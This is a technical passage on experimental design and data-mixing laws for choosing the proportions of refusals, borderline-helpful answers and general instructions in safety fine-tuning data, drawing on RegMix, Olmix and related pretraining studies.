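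Taking logits of measured rates fails when a model gives no unsafe answers, because the logit of zero is minus infinity. Logistic regression avoids this by fitting the counts directly, such as 0 unsafe answers out of 200. *Nonlinear Logistic Regression Mixture Experiment Modeling for Binary Data* (2020) extends the method to mixtures whose components fall into groups, and estimates how to weight the members of each group. That might suit a developer with several sources of refusals. Ordinary logistic regression treats every answer as independent, so it ignores the variation between training runs, and its standard errors will be too small unless the developer corrects for this.

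**Inverse terms.** Minitab's *Models, the terms that they fit, and the type of blending* describes adding terms such as $1/x_1$ for responses that change sharply when a component is nearly absent. This requires a lower limit above zero, which the example has, at 5% refusals. A straight line in $1/x_1$ through the results at 5% and 65% refusals predicts 5.3% unsafe compliance at the centre, where the measured value was 6%. That is better than either quadratic, with only two coefficients. These numbers are invented, but the shape is a natural one to try if most of the safety comes from the first refusals.

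**Check blends.** A developer can also test a few blends that weren't used to fit the equation, such as the three axial ones. These are particularly useful when two plausible equations give different predictions. In the last row of the table, the quadratic and the logit version differ by only 2.3 points, so a single run would be weak evidence for either one if the run error were 2.5. It would be better to find a blend where the predictions differ more, or to repeat the run.

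**A smaller region.** Finally, the developer can raise the lower limits on the data proportions and run the design on a smaller triangle. Anderson and colleagues tell of a statistician who complained that nothing less than a fourth-degree polynomial would fit, because performance collapsed in one part of the region. Their answer was to ignore that part, since nobody wanted those blends. In the unsafe compliance example, most of the difficulty in fitting comes from blends with almost no refusals, so leaving them out would let a quadratic fit the rest much more closely.

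But a smaller triangle makes the differences between blends harder to see. Halving every side shrinks an interaction coefficient to a quarter of its size but leaves its standard error at $4.9\sigma$. The coefficient of −48 would become −12, about one standard error, and the developer could no longer tell the curved surface from a flat one. It therefore makes sense to start with a fairly wide region, even if the equation fits it imperfectly, and narrow it once the results show which blends are hopeless.

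## Data-mixing laws from pretraining

Pretraining teams face the same problem with more components. They must divide the training text among web pages, source code, books, scientific papers and other sources, and they can usually afford only one full-size run. Since 2024, several groups have published ways to choose the blend from smaller runs. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a team trains a "swarm" of proxy models on different blends, fits an equation that predicts performance from the blend, and picks the blend with the best prediction. A developer who runs a lattice design and fits a Scheffé polynomial follows the same three steps.

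Pretraining researchers carry out the same steps differently. They usually draw their blends at random and fit other equations, many of which they call *data-mixing laws*. They have tested their choices on far more runs than any published safety study has, so their results are worth knowing even though the response they measure is almost always a loss and never a refusal rate.

### RegMix: random blends and decision trees

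In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 small models, each on a different 1-billion-token blend of 17 domains from the Pile, a public collection of text. They recorded each model's validation loss on the Pile's web pages because that loss correlated most strongly with performance on other tests.

Liu and colleagues drew the blends from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to pick random points in a simplex. It has one parameter $\alpha_i$ per domain, and the average share of domain $i$ is $\alpha_i/\sum_j\alpha_j$. The larger the sum, the closer the draws stay to that average. They set the parameters in proportion to the amount of text in each domain, then multiplied them all by a factor between 0.1 and 5. At low factors, one or two domains make up nearly all of a blend, and blends become more balanced as the factor rises.

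For the equation, they compared linear regression with LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees:

$$\hat y(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t(x).$$

Each tree $h_t$ applies a few tests to the blend, such as whether web pages exceed 20%, and returns a number that depends on the outcomes. Each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. If a tree tests the share of web pages first and source code second, the effect of code can depend on the share of web pages. The trees can therefore represent any interaction or sudden threshold, but they have to learn these patterns from the results.

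Liu and colleagues fitted their predictor to 512 results. For models of 1 billion parameters, its predicted order of 64 unseen blends had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true order, compared with 0.88 for linear regression. (Mao and Du later fitted Scheffé polynomials to the same runs.) Liu and colleagues then predicted the loss for a large number of simulated blends (a million take less than 10 seconds of processor time) and averaged the best 100. Averaging makes the choice less dependent on any single blend that looks good because of an error in the fit.

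The 512 runs used about 2% as much compute as one run of the larger model. The chosen blend beat all 64 random ones, and its average benchmark score was 47.3%, against 45.1% for the proportions the Pile's creators picked. However, training on web pages alone scored 46.8%, so testing that one mixture would have been enough to get most of the improvement.

Liu and colleagues also found that training 512 models on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than training 128 models on 0.8 billion each. A fine-tuning team could likewise test more blends on smaller datasets, but only if the best blend doesn't change with dataset size.

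### The exponential law

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, started with two domains, source code and web pages. They trained models on five blends, from 25% to 75% code, and measured the loss on each domain. Once they had subtracted a constant, the logarithm of the loss fell in a straight line as the domain's share rose. They extended this to $M$ domains:

$$L_i=c_i+k_i\exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{M}t_{ij}r_j\Big).$$

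Here $L_i$ is the loss on domain $i$, $r_j$ is the share of domain $j$ in the mixture, and $c_i$ is the part of the loss that changing the mixture cannot remove. A negative $t_{ij}$ means that training on domain $j$ reduces the loss on domain $i$.

To test the equation, they added books as a third domain and varied the shares in steps of one eighth. Of the 45 possible blends, they kept the 32 that would not have used up all the text in any domain. These make up most of a {3, 8} lattice, so the design was closer to Scheffé's than to random sampling. They fitted the equation to 24 blends and used it to predict the loss for the other eight. The average error for web pages was 0.008, compared with 0.10 for always guessing the midpoint of the highest and lowest loss.

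Like an ordinary linear equation for mixtures, the equation has a redundant coefficient because the shares sum to 1. Adding $\ln k_i$ to every $t_{ij}$ has the same effect as multiplying by $k_i$, so Chen and colleagues drop $k_i$ and call the result the *log-linear* model. It has $M+1$ coefficients, which is 4 for three components and 18 for 17 components, compared with 6 and 153 for a quadratic Scheffé polynomial.

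It saves coefficients by having none for pairs of components. Suppose the results at two corners exceed the floor $c$ by $A$ and $B$. On a logarithmic scale, the curve between the corners is straight, so the result at the midpoint exceeds the floor by $\sqrt{AB}$. Putting this into the formula for a Scheffé interaction coefficient gives

$$\beta_{ij}=4\big(c+\sqrt{AB}\big)-2\big(2c+A+B\big)=-2\big(\sqrt A-\sqrt B\big)^2.$$

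The coefficient is never positive, and the corners and the floor determine its size. The law can therefore describe diminishing returns, but not two kinds of data that work unusually well or badly together. It also puts the lowest value of any single response at a corner, so a balanced blend can be best only when the developer cares about several responses at once, as with unsafe compliance and over-refusal.

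The safety experiment by Li and colleagues, with its two pure datasets and even split, shows how much the choice of equation can matter. Each equation has three coefficients for two components, so both match all three results exactly. They differ in between. For a dataset with 75% harmful requests and 25% harmless ones that sound harmful, they predict:

| Equation | Unsafe compliance | Over-refusal |
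|---|---|---|
| Quadratic Scheffé polynomial | 0.7% | 39.7% |
| Exponential law | 2.7% | 38.2% |

The exponential's prediction for unsafe compliance is more believable than the quadratic's. The model trained only on refusals of harmful requests complied with 2.1% of the test requests, and the quadratic predicts an even lower rate if helpful answers replace a quarter of those refusals. Nobody has tested this blend, but comparing the equations there would take only one or two runs.

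Ye and colleagues wanted to predict losses at full scale, where the runs needed to fit the law would have taken too much compute. They trained models of 70 to 410 million parameters on 20 blends of another collection, RedPajama. For each blend, they used standard scaling laws to extrapolate the loss to a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and then fitted the exponential law to the extrapolated losses. A model trained on the blend they chose reached the default blend's final loss in 73% of the training steps.

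"Data Mixing Laws" also tests *continual pretraining*, which resumes the training of a finished model on new data and is closer to safety fine-tuning than pretraining from scratch is. The paper trains a 70-million-parameter model on four blends of Python code and the model's original data, then uses the fitted curves to predict the share of Python at which the loss on the original data would be no worse than before. A run at that share confirmed the prediction. A fine-tuning team might similarly ask how many refusals it can add before general ability drops. Four runs were enough here, but the blends had only two components and the loss changed very smoothly with their proportions.

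### The power law of BiMix

Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BiMix*, use a simpler equation that also includes the number of training steps, $s$:

$$L_i=A_i\,r_i^{-\alpha_i}\,\big(C_i+B_i\,s^{-\beta_i}\big).$$

If the number of steps is fixed, the bracket is a constant, and only two coefficients per domain remain. The loss on a domain then depends only on that domain's share of the dataset, so other domains affect it only by reducing that share. Doubling the share multiplies the loss by $2^{-\alpha_i}$.

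Because the equation has so few coefficients, Ge and colleagues needed only four blends to fit it, though they measured each model at up to 20 points during training. On two other blends of the Pile, the fitted equation explained an average of 97% of the variation in loss across the 22 domains, and 79% in the worst domain. They caution that the law may fail under extreme conditions, and the shares in their experiments ranged from 0.07% to 73%. It does fail at zero, where it predicts an infinite loss, even though a model that has never trained on a domain still predicts its text moderately well. Ye and colleagues rejected power laws for this reason.

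The RegMix runs cast doubt on the assumption that only a domain's own share matters. Liu and colleagues plotted loss against share on logarithmic scales, where a power law gives a straight line. The points for a mathematics domain lay close to a line, but those for most other domains, including web pages, were widely scattered.

The assumption looks even worse for over-refusal. Between v2 and v3 of the Manacá model, the share of helpful answers to sensitive requests fell. A power law based on that share alone would predict more over-refusal, but over-refusal fell by about half, probably because general instructions had also diluted the refusals. A law based on the share of refusals would handle this case better, but it would predict the same effect whether general instructions or helpful answers replaced the refusals.

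### Later comparisons of the equations

In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) tested these equations on the 64 larger models from RegMix. They fitted each equation to some of the models and used it to predict the other models' losses on all 17 domains.

| Equation | Average relative error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential law | 7.0% | 0.059 |
| LightGBM, as in RegMix | 6.5% | 0.136 |
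| BiMix | 3.0% | 0.144 |
| Additive law | 2.2% | 0.052 |
| Dai and Zheng's own equation | 1.5% | 0.034 |

The additive law, from *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, gives each domain its own power-law term. BiMix has a lower relative error than the exponential law but a higher absolute error, so the test doesn't show which is better. LightGBM's poor performance is less surprising given that it had fewer than 64 results to learn from instead of 512.

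Dai and Zheng also propose that domains interact because a model can learn only a limited number of skills. Domains share basic skills, such as grammar, but their specialised skills compete for the remaining capacity. If one domain gets a larger share of the data, the model learns more of that domain's rare skills and fewer of the other domains'. This makes sense for a small model trained from scratch on billions of tokens, but probably not for an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 2,400 examples, which has plenty of capacity. Refusals and helpful answers conflict because they pair similar requests with opposite responses, and an equation that works for competition over capacity may not work for this kind of conflict.

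Comparisons of the final blends are less informative. Ge and colleagues report that a model trained on their blend reached the baseline's loss in half as many steps as one trained on Ye and colleagues' blend. *Chameleon* (2025) reports a similar advantage for its own method. But Ye and colleagues had chosen their blend to reduce loss on the Pile, and both later studies used a different dataset. *Chameleon* acknowledges that this may have put the blend at a disadvantage. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also found that existing methods performed inconsistently, and attributed this to inaccurate coefficients in the methods' mixing laws.

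### Olmix: how large a proxy and how many runs

Each method so far used its own proxy size, number of runs and equation, usually with little evidence for those choices. *Olmix*, developed during the preparation of Olmo 3's pretraining data, is the most thorough attempt to test these choices separately. Most of the tests divided a large collection of web pages into 24 topics and used proxies with 30 million parameters to choose a blend for a model with 1 billion. The response was *bits per byte*, averaged over 52 tasks. It measures how improbable the correct answer to a test question is under the model, relative to the answer's length, so lower is better.

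In Olmix, Chen and colleagues trained proxies and 1-billion-parameter models on the same blends and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was only 0.73 for proxies with 1 million parameters, but about 0.89 or higher from 15 million upwards. This agrees with RegMix on how small a proxy can be, even though RegMix succeeded with models labelled "1M". Chen and colleagues found from the RegMix code that those models were closer to 15 million parameters. Most of the gap seems to come from counting, because RegMix leaves out the embedding table, which converts tokens into numbers and accounts for nearly 13 million of the parameters in Olmix's 15-million model.

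They also support what Liu and colleagues call *rank invariance*, the assumption that small and large models rank blends in the same order. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, identifies it as the core assumption of RegMix. Ye and colleagues dispute it, citing studies in which the ranking changed with model size and the amount of training. Both sides may be right, because a correlation of 0.9 over widely scattered blends shows that a proxy can separate good blends from bad ones, but it could still put the best five in the wrong order.

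To find out how the number of runs should grow with the number of domains $m$, the team tried $c(m+1)$ runs for 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains, with $c$ from 1 to 5. They measured how far the chosen blend fell short of the best one they had found for that set of domains. This shortfall varied with $c$ in nearly the same way for all four sets, and was close to zero from $c=3$ onwards. They recommend at least $3(m+1)$ runs with the log-linear model. For 24 domains, that is 75 runs, whereas a quadratic Scheffé polynomial would need 300 just to determine its coefficients.

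Ye and colleagues had also found that the number need not grow quadratically, because most of their $t_{ij}$ were close to zero. Chen and colleagues, however, present their own finding as contradicting an assumption by Ye and colleagues that it must.

The rule amounts to three runs per coefficient, and ordinary regression theory suggests why the curves coincide. If an equation has $p$ coefficients and $n$ runs with error variance $\sigma^2$, the average variance of its predictions at the tested blends is

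$$\frac{p}{n}\,\sigma^2.$$

With $n=3p$, this is $\sigma^2/3$ for any number of domains. The result is exact only for equations linear in their coefficients, but it should be roughly right for the log-linear model.

For three components, the rule gives 12 runs, which many fine-tuning teams can afford. However, the smallest set in the test had six domains, and in the formula, precision also depends on $\sigma$. If repeated runs on one blend have a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points in over-refusal, 12 runs and four coefficients give an average standard error of 1.4 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take 25 runs. A team should therefore treat 12 as a minimum.

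### Olmix: which equation to fit

The best equation depended on the number of runs. Chen and colleagues compared several equations on the 24 topics, using between 25 and 118 runs. With 25 runs, an adapted version of the BiMix power law predicted new blends best. With 75 or more, the log-linear model consistently predicted best, and with 128 it also led to the best full-size model. LightGBM still fitted poorly with 118 runs. Every earlier paper had tested its equation with a suitable number of runs, which helps explain why each could report that its equation worked well.

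The comparison did not include Scheffé polynomials, so it doesn't show whether a developer should prefer the log-linear model to a quadratic for three components. It does suggest avoiding decision trees when only a dozen runs are available.

Fitting a separate equation for each task worked better than fitting one to the average. Predicted and actual results correlated at 0.98 with separate equations and 0.87 with a single one, and the resulting 1-billion-parameter models scored 0.765 and 0.774 bits per byte respectively (lower is better). Grouping the tasks into mathematics, code and question answering gave a better fit than the single equation, but the resulting model scored slightly worse, at 0.777.

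For safety data, this is a good reason to fit unsafe compliance and over-refusal separately, rather than first combining them into one score, as the Manacá team did in its sweep. A developer could also fit an equation for each type of harmful request, but dividing a set of 200 prompts among ten types leaves only 20 for each, and the noise might outweigh the better fit.

### Olmix: where to put the runs

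Chen and colleagues compared *dense* sampling, in which every blend contains every domain, with *sparse* sampling, which sets shares below 5% to zero. Sparse sampling worked better for the 24 web topics, and dense sampling for seven whole sources, such as scientific papers, code and Wikipedia. They suggest this is because some web topics are worthless, so it helps to have runs without them, whereas somebody had already judged the sources useful.

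The three components of a safety blend are more like the sources, because a developer includes each one for a reason and seldom expects its best share to be zero. This is another argument for setting lower limits and adding runs inside the triangle, since a plain simplex-lattice design is very sparse.

The team also tried centring the random blends on different points. Centring them on the natural proportions (how much text is available for each topic) gave 0.765 bits per byte. Centring them on the best blend from an earlier round gave almost the same result, 0.763, but centring them on a deliberately bad blend gave 0.797. A rough idea of where the good blends are seems to be enough to choose the centre.

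### Repetition limits

Pretraining teams can run out of good text. If a blend calls for 40% code and code makes up only 5% of the available text, a run long enough to use an amount equal to the whole collection would go through the code eight times. Earlier research cited by Chen and colleagues found that about four repetitions do little harm, so they set a limit:

$$p_j\le\frac{kN_j}{R},$$

where $p_j$ is the share of domain $j$, $N_j$ is the number of tokens it has, $R$ is the total for the full-size run, and $k=4$. They could apply this limit to the proxy runs, to the final optimisation or to both.

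| Proxy runs | Final optimisation | Most repetitions | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Free | 5 | 0.775 |
| Free | Limited | 4 | 0.765 |
| Limited | Limited | 4 | 0.786 |

The best approach was to sample blends without the limit and apply it only when choosing the final one. Chen and colleagues think the runs sampled within the limit covered too little of the space of blends. This makes sense, because a domain's effect is hard to estimate when its share barely changes between runs.

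Classical designs for restricted mixtures instead put all the runs inside the feasible region, and Mao and Du likewise judge a design by the average uncertainty over that region.

The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because the limits have different causes. A repetition limit applies to the full-size run. A proxy run of 3 billion tokens can contain 40% code without repeating any, provided there are 1.2 billion tokens of code. The result is valid information about the effect of code, even though nobody could use that blend at full size. A floor of 5% refusals is there because unsafe compliance may rise so steeply below it that including those blends would distort the fit everywhere else.

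A fine-tuning team could therefore design its experiments around the limits that exclude badly behaved blends, and apply limits caused by a shortage of data only at the end. Suppose it has 800 helpful answers to sensitive requests and plans a final dataset of 10,000 examples. Without repetition, these answers can't exceed 8% of the dataset. In experiments with 2,000 examples, they could make up as much as 40%, which would give a much better estimate of their effect and of whether writing more is worth the cost. This works only if proportions matter more than counts, which the team should check. If the experiments use the full 10,000 examples, a 40% blend would use every answer five times, so the results would also include the effect of repetition.

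The limit of four may also be wrong for fine-tuning, where developers commonly make several passes through the data. With three passes, the model trains twelve times on an answer that appears four times in the dataset.

### Holding back from the predicted optimum

With the log-linear model, a computer can find the exact blend with the lowest predicted response. Chen and colleagues got better models by not using it. They added a penalty for moving away from the natural proportions $p_0$:

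$$\min_p\;\hat f(p)+\lambda\sum_jp_j\ln\frac{p_j}{p_{0j}}.$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when $p=p_0$ and grows as the two blends become more different. With $\lambda=0.05$, the predicted result was necessarily worse than at the exact optimum, but the 1-billion-parameter model trained on that blend did better than the one trained on the exact optimum.

The exact optimum performs worse than predicted because, among thousands of possible blends, the one that ranks first is likely to have a prediction error in its favour. Averaging the top 100 blends, as RegMix does, is another remedy.

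Safety data has no natural proportions, since the number of refusals in a dataset mostly reflects how many its creators chose to generate. A blend that already works is a more sensible $p_0$. Suppose this is 25% refusals, 25% borderline-helpful answers and 50% general instructions, and the equation predicts better results at 35/35/30. The divergence between the two blends is 0.082. If over-refusal is measured from 0 to 1 and $\lambda=0.05$, the penalty is 0.004, so the predicted improvement must exceed 0.4 percentage points to justify the new blend. When predictions are uncertain by 1 or 2 points, a larger $\lambda$ seems appropriate, perhaps 0.2, which would raise the threshold to 1.6 points.

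### When the data changes

Most of the methods above assume a fixed set of domains, but the Olmo team kept adding, removing and revising datasets. Chen and colleagues therefore tested *mixture reuse*, which freezes the ratios among unchanged domains and treats them as one component. If three old domains have shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, and new runs suggest giving the old data 40% and a new domain 60%, the final shares are 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. Over five updates, mixture reuse achieved 95% of the improvement from recomputing the full mixture each time, with 216 proxy runs instead of 832.

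Freezing a ratio works less well when the frozen and new domains affect the same tasks. Refusals and borderline-helpful answers both affect over-refusal, so a team that rewrites its borderline answers shouldn't assume that the old ratio of refusals to general instructions is still best. With three components, freezing one ratio also saves only three runs, reducing the number from 12 to 9 by the $3(m+1)$ rule.

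### Refusal rates compared with pretraining losses

Loss is a much smoother response variable than refusal rate. A validation set may contain millions of tokens, each contributing a graded number to the loss, while an answer to a harmless prompt counts only as a refusal or not. A model could become steadily more inclined to refuse with no change in its measured refusal rate, then begin refusing many prompts at once when refusal becomes the more probable answer. The high rank correlations in RegMix and *Olmix* depend partly on how precisely researchers can measure loss, and refusal rates from a few hundred prompts would almost certainly give lower correlations.

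Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, show one way to get from smooth losses to a rate. They predict the accuracy on a benchmark $b$ from a list of validation losses $L_1,\dots,L_N$ with a logistic curve:

$$\text{Acc}_b=C_b+\frac{A_b}{1+\exp\big(\sum_nk_{bn}L_n+B_b\big)}.$$

The curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so the same change in loss can have a large effect on accuracy or almost none. The three researchers fitted it to 14 benchmarks with small errors. They needed more than 200 validation sets, but they could get many data points from each training run by measuring the losses and accuracy at several stages.

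A safety team could try something similar by measuring the probability the model assigns to a refusal and to a helpful answer for each test prompt, fitting the exponential law to those smooth quantities, and then using a logistic curve to predict the refusal rate. None of these pretraining studies measured refusals, so it is not yet known whether this works.

The exponential law may also be useful when fitted directly to rates. In the invented example from the previous section, a law with a floor of 0.5% can be fitted through the three corner results for unsafe compliance, and it comes within 2 percentage points of all three midpoints. At the centre it predicts 8.7%, compared with a measured 6% and the quadratic's prediction of 10.6%. It has four coefficients instead of the quadratic's six, and it can't predict a negative rate as long as the floor is at least zero. The lack of a coefficient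 for pairs is a bigger risk for over-refusal, which might depend on a specific combination of refusals and counterexamples.

The tiny proxy models used in pretraining don't work for fine-tuning. A model with 30 million parameters can assign a probability to a correct answer, which is all that bits per byte requires, but it can't follow instructions well enough for its refusals to be informative. The Manacá results suggest that 1.7 billion parameters are enough in at least one language. If the final model has 8 billion parameters, a 1.7-billion-parameter proxy saves perhaps four-fifths of the compute per run, whereas RegMix ran all 512 of its proxies with about 2% of the compute of one larger run.

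Fine-tuning teams have less need for small proxy models than pretraining teams do. Each of Li and colleagues' safety runs took about one GPU-hour, so a team with a dataset of that size could do all 12 runs on the final model instead of relying on a small model to rank blends correctly. With so few runs, it matters more that each one tests an informative blend, and random sampling leaves that to chance.

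## Choosing runs by computer: optimal designs and their test on pretraining data

A developer planning a dozen runs can use a computer program to choose which blends to test. The program takes an equation, a region of allowed blends and a number of runs, then searches for the set of blends, called an *optimal design*, that would make the fitted equation most precise. This method works in regions where no lattice fits, such as a triangle with its corners cut off by upper limits on the proportions. The developer can also use the theory behind it to compare two designs before training any models.

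Mao and Du applied this method to RegMix's pretraining runs and concluded that planned blends could have served the same purpose as the random ones with fewer models. Their evidence is a simulation, so their conclusion depends on its assumptions.

### The information matrix

For a quadratic in three components, each blend $x$ gives a column of six numbers, $f(x)$, one for each term of the equation. The first three are the shares, and the other three are the products of shares 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3.

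An even split of the first two components gives (½, ½, 0, ¼, 0, 0). Multiplying every number in the list by every other produces a 6 × 6 table, and adding up the tables from all $n$ runs produces the *information matrix*:

$$M=\sum_{r=1}^{n}f(x_r)f(x_r)^\top.$$

If $\sigma$ is the run error, the variances and covariances of the fitted coefficients are the entries of $\sigma^2M^{-1}$. The variance of the predicted response at any blend $x$ is

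$$\text{Var}\,\hat y(x)=\sigma^2f(x)^\top M^{-1}f(x).$$

The matrix depends only on which blends are run, so a developer can calculate it before training anything. If it has no inverse, the runs can't determine the coefficients. Manacá's nine blends have this problem because they lie on two lines.

A *D-optimal* design maximizes the determinant of $M$. This minimizes the volume of the coefficients' joint confidence region, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det M}$, so the coefficients are precise as a group. An *I-optimal* design minimizes the average prediction variance over the experimental region. Goos, Jones and Syafitri, in *I-optimal design of mixture experiments*, argue that this suits mixture experiments better, because most experimenters want to predict responses and find a good blend. A developer choosing fine-tuning data has the same goals.

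### The I-criterion for two six-run designs

The average prediction variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\text{tr}(M^{-1}W)}{\text{area of the region}},\qquad W=\int f(x)f(x)^\top dx,$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The *moment matrix* $W$ describes the region and doesn't depend on the runs. Mao and Du give its entries for three components. Both matrices are symmetric, so the trace is also the sum of the products of their matching entries, which is easy to calculate by hand.

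For the six-point lattice, the entries of $M^{-1}$ follow from the formulas for the coefficients, $\beta_1=y_1$ and $\beta_{12}=4y_{12}-2y_1-2y_2$. In units of $\sigma^2$, the variance of $\beta_{12}$ is 24, its covariance with $\beta_1$ is −2, and its covariance with $\beta_{13}$ is 4 because both formulas contain $-2y_1$.

| Pair of terms | Entries of this kind | Value in $W$ | Value in $M^{-1}$ | Contribution |
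|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_1$ | 3 | 1/12 | 1 | 1/4 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 6 | 1/24 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ and $x_1x_2$ | 12 | 1/60 | −2 | −2/5 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2x_3$ | 6 | 1/120 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ | 3 | 1/180 | 24 | 2/5 |
| $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_3$ | 6 | 1/360 | 4 | 1/15 |

The contributions add up to 19/60. The area of the triangle in these coordinates is ½, so the average variance is $0.63\sigma^2$. (Mao and Du leave out the area and take the logarithm, neither of which changes the ranking of designs.)

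Replacing the three midpoints with the axial blends, such as (⅔, ⅙, ⅙), keeps the design at six runs but raises the trace to 193/180 and the average variance to $2.14\sigma^2$, which is 3.4 times that of the lattice design. A developer would need about 20 runs at these blends to match the precision of six lattice runs.

Moving runs into the interior doesn't improve predictions there. At the centre, both designs have a prediction variance of $0.63\sigma^2$. At the axial blends, the lattice has a variance of $0.48\sigma^2$ without any runs there, while the axial design, which does run them, has $\sigma^2$. At the midpoints of the sides, the axial design's variance is seven times the lattice's. If the quadratic is correct, widely spaced runs estimate it best, and the fit at the edges determines the predictions in the middle. However, a design with no runs in the middle can't reveal whether the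 quadratic is wrong there.

### Adding a seventh run

With one more run, the two criteria give different advice. Goos and colleagues show that repeating any one of the six lattice blends is D-optimal, so that criterion doesn't distinguish between them. The average prediction variance does:

| Seventh run | Average variance |
|---|---|
| Repeat a corner | $0.62\sigma^2$ |
| Repeat a midpoint | $0.54\sigma^2$ |
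| Add the centre | $0.50\sigma^2$ |

(These are exact calculations, and the published values differ by less than 0.005.) Software that maximises the determinant could therefore recommend repeating a corner, even though this hardly helps. In a large I-optimal experiment with three components, each midpoint gets about 20% of the runs, and the centre and each corner get about 10% apiece.

Goos and colleagues also found that programs that pick runs from a list of candidate blends often miss the best design, because the usual lists leave out some of the blends it needs. They recommend algorithms that adjust the proportions directly. If a developer's software requires a list, the list should include blends of all three components.

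### How the equation changes the best design

Jiang et al. and Goos et al. both show that the best design for a linear equation puts equal numbers of runs at the corners and none elsewhere. This design would be a bad choice for safety data. In the experiment by Li et al., runs at the corners alone would not have shown how well the even split did.

The next table gives the average variance of three six-run designs under each equation, in units of $\sigma^2$.

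| Design | Linear equation | Quadratic equation |
|---|---|---|
| Each corner twice | 0.25 | Cannot fit |
| Corners and midpoints | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Corners and axial blends | 0.30 | 2.14 |

The lattice and the corners-only design are equally good for fitting a linear equation, but the corners-only design is useless if the surface turns out to be curved. The lattice is therefore the safer choice, and using it sacrifices little if the surface is flat.

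A developer usually doesn't know in advance which equation will fit. Mao and Du therefore use a *model-robust* criterion that averages over two:

$$\mathcal I_{\text{rob}}=\tfrac12\log\text{tr}(M_1^{-1}W_1)+\tfrac12\log\text{tr}(M_2^{-1}W_2),$$

where the subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the linear and quadratic equations. Lower is better. Because of the logarithms, halving the variance under one equation exactly makes up for doubling it under the other. The criterion rules out the corners-only design, whose variance under the quadratic is infinite. However, it protects only against uncertainty between these two equations. If over-refusal jumps at some threshold, both equations are wrong, and the design may have no runs near the jump.

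### A second analysis of the RegMix runs

RegMix's 512 small models provide a rare public dataset for testing these ideas on language models. Mao and Du first asked whether the quadratic describes it better than a linear equation. With 17 domains, the quadratic adds 136 interaction terms. They compared the two fits with

$$F=\frac{(\text{RSS}_{\text{lin}}-\text{RSS}_{\text{quad}})/136}{\text{RSS}_{\text{quad}}/359},$$

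where RSS is the sum of the squared errors that remain after fitting, and 359 is the number of runs minus the 153 coefficients. The result was 6.51, with a p-value below 0.001. This means that the interactions removed about 71% of the squared error left by the linear equation, whereas 136 useless terms would have removed about 27% by chance.

Their *sparse* version, which penalises large coefficients, kept all 17 linear terms and 63 of the 136 interactions. They chose the penalty by cross-validation (fitting on part of the data and testing on the rest), and the chosen value was only 1.4 times the smallest they tried. This suggests that the data supported little simplification, and that the 73 dropped interactions may not all be zero.

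Web text had only a moderate linear coefficient, but it was part of all four of the strongest interactions, with coefficients from −2.24 to −2.62. The strongest was with scientific papers, and it means that an even split of the two has a loss 0.66 lower than the average of their pure blends. Mao and Du conclude that the value of web text is mainly "relational", meaning that it comes from combination with other domains. Some domains combined badly, such as mathematics problems and biomedical abstracts, which had a coefficient of +1.62. Mao and Du attribute this to redundancy or competition.

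Diminishing returns from web text could explain its interactions just as well, particularly since RegMix measured the loss on web pages.

The linear coefficients are harder to believe. The Enron emails have the lowest, so the equation predicts a lower loss from training only on corporate emails than from training only on web pages. Mao and Du warn against reading the coefficients as predictions for pure domains. The penalty may also contribute to the odd ranking, because it pulls coefficients towards zero, the lowest possible loss, and has the most influence on domains that the runs contain little of. The five domains with the lowest coefficients are all among the smallest in the Pile.

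### How well the equations ranked new blends

At three model sizes, Mao and Du used the fitted equations to rank blends that they had not used for fitting. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual orders, with 95% intervals.

| Model size | Blends | Linear | Sparse quadratic | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 256 | 0.902 (0.869–0.925) | 0.937 (0.914–0.952) | 0.990 (0.986–0.992) |
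| 60M | 256 | 0.892 (0.859–0.917) | 0.939 (0.916–0.954) | 0.986 (0.979–0.989) |
| 1B | 64 | 0.879 (0.767–0.942) | 0.975 (0.949–0.985) | 0.962 (0.913–0.982) |

The quadratic has the highest correlation for the 1-billion-parameter models, but its lead over LightGBM is not statistically clear. Mao and Du describe the two methods as comparable because the intervals overlap and the test has only 64 blends. An interval for the difference in correlation would be a better comparison, since both methods ranked the same blends, but Mao and Du don't report one.

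They also count how many pairs of blends each method put in the right order. For the largest models, the quadratic ordered 93.7% of pairs correctly and LightGBM 92.7%. The intervals for these percentages are probably too narrow, because Mao and Du resampled the 2,016 pairs as if they were independent, although the pairs come from only 64 blends.

The quadratic is at least a useful approximation, and it clearly outperformed the linear equation on the largest models. But LightGBM's higher correlations at the two smaller sizes suggest that the real surface has features the quadratic lacks.

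### The design simulation

Next, Mao and Du asked how many runs RegMix would have needed with planned blends. They used *simulated annealing*, a search that makes random changes to a design and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. With it they built model-robust designs of 160 to 512 runs. For each size, they did the following 1,000 times:

1. Take the "true" loss at each planned blend from the sparse quadratic they had fitted to the real runs.
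2. Add random noise, with its size estimated from the errors of that fit.
3. Fit a new sparse quadratic to these simulated results.
4. Rank the 64 held-out blends and measure how well the ranking matches the reference order.

About 350 planned runs ranked the blends as well as the original 512 random ones. Mao and Du describe this as about 25% fewer runs, but 25% fewer would be 384, and 350 is 32% fewer. With 512 runs, the planned design did better than the original.

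They also compared the planned design of 512 runs with 1,000 random designs of the same size. Under the sparse quadratic, the random designs' average prediction variance was 12 to 14 times that of the planned design, which is a relative efficiency of 7–8%.

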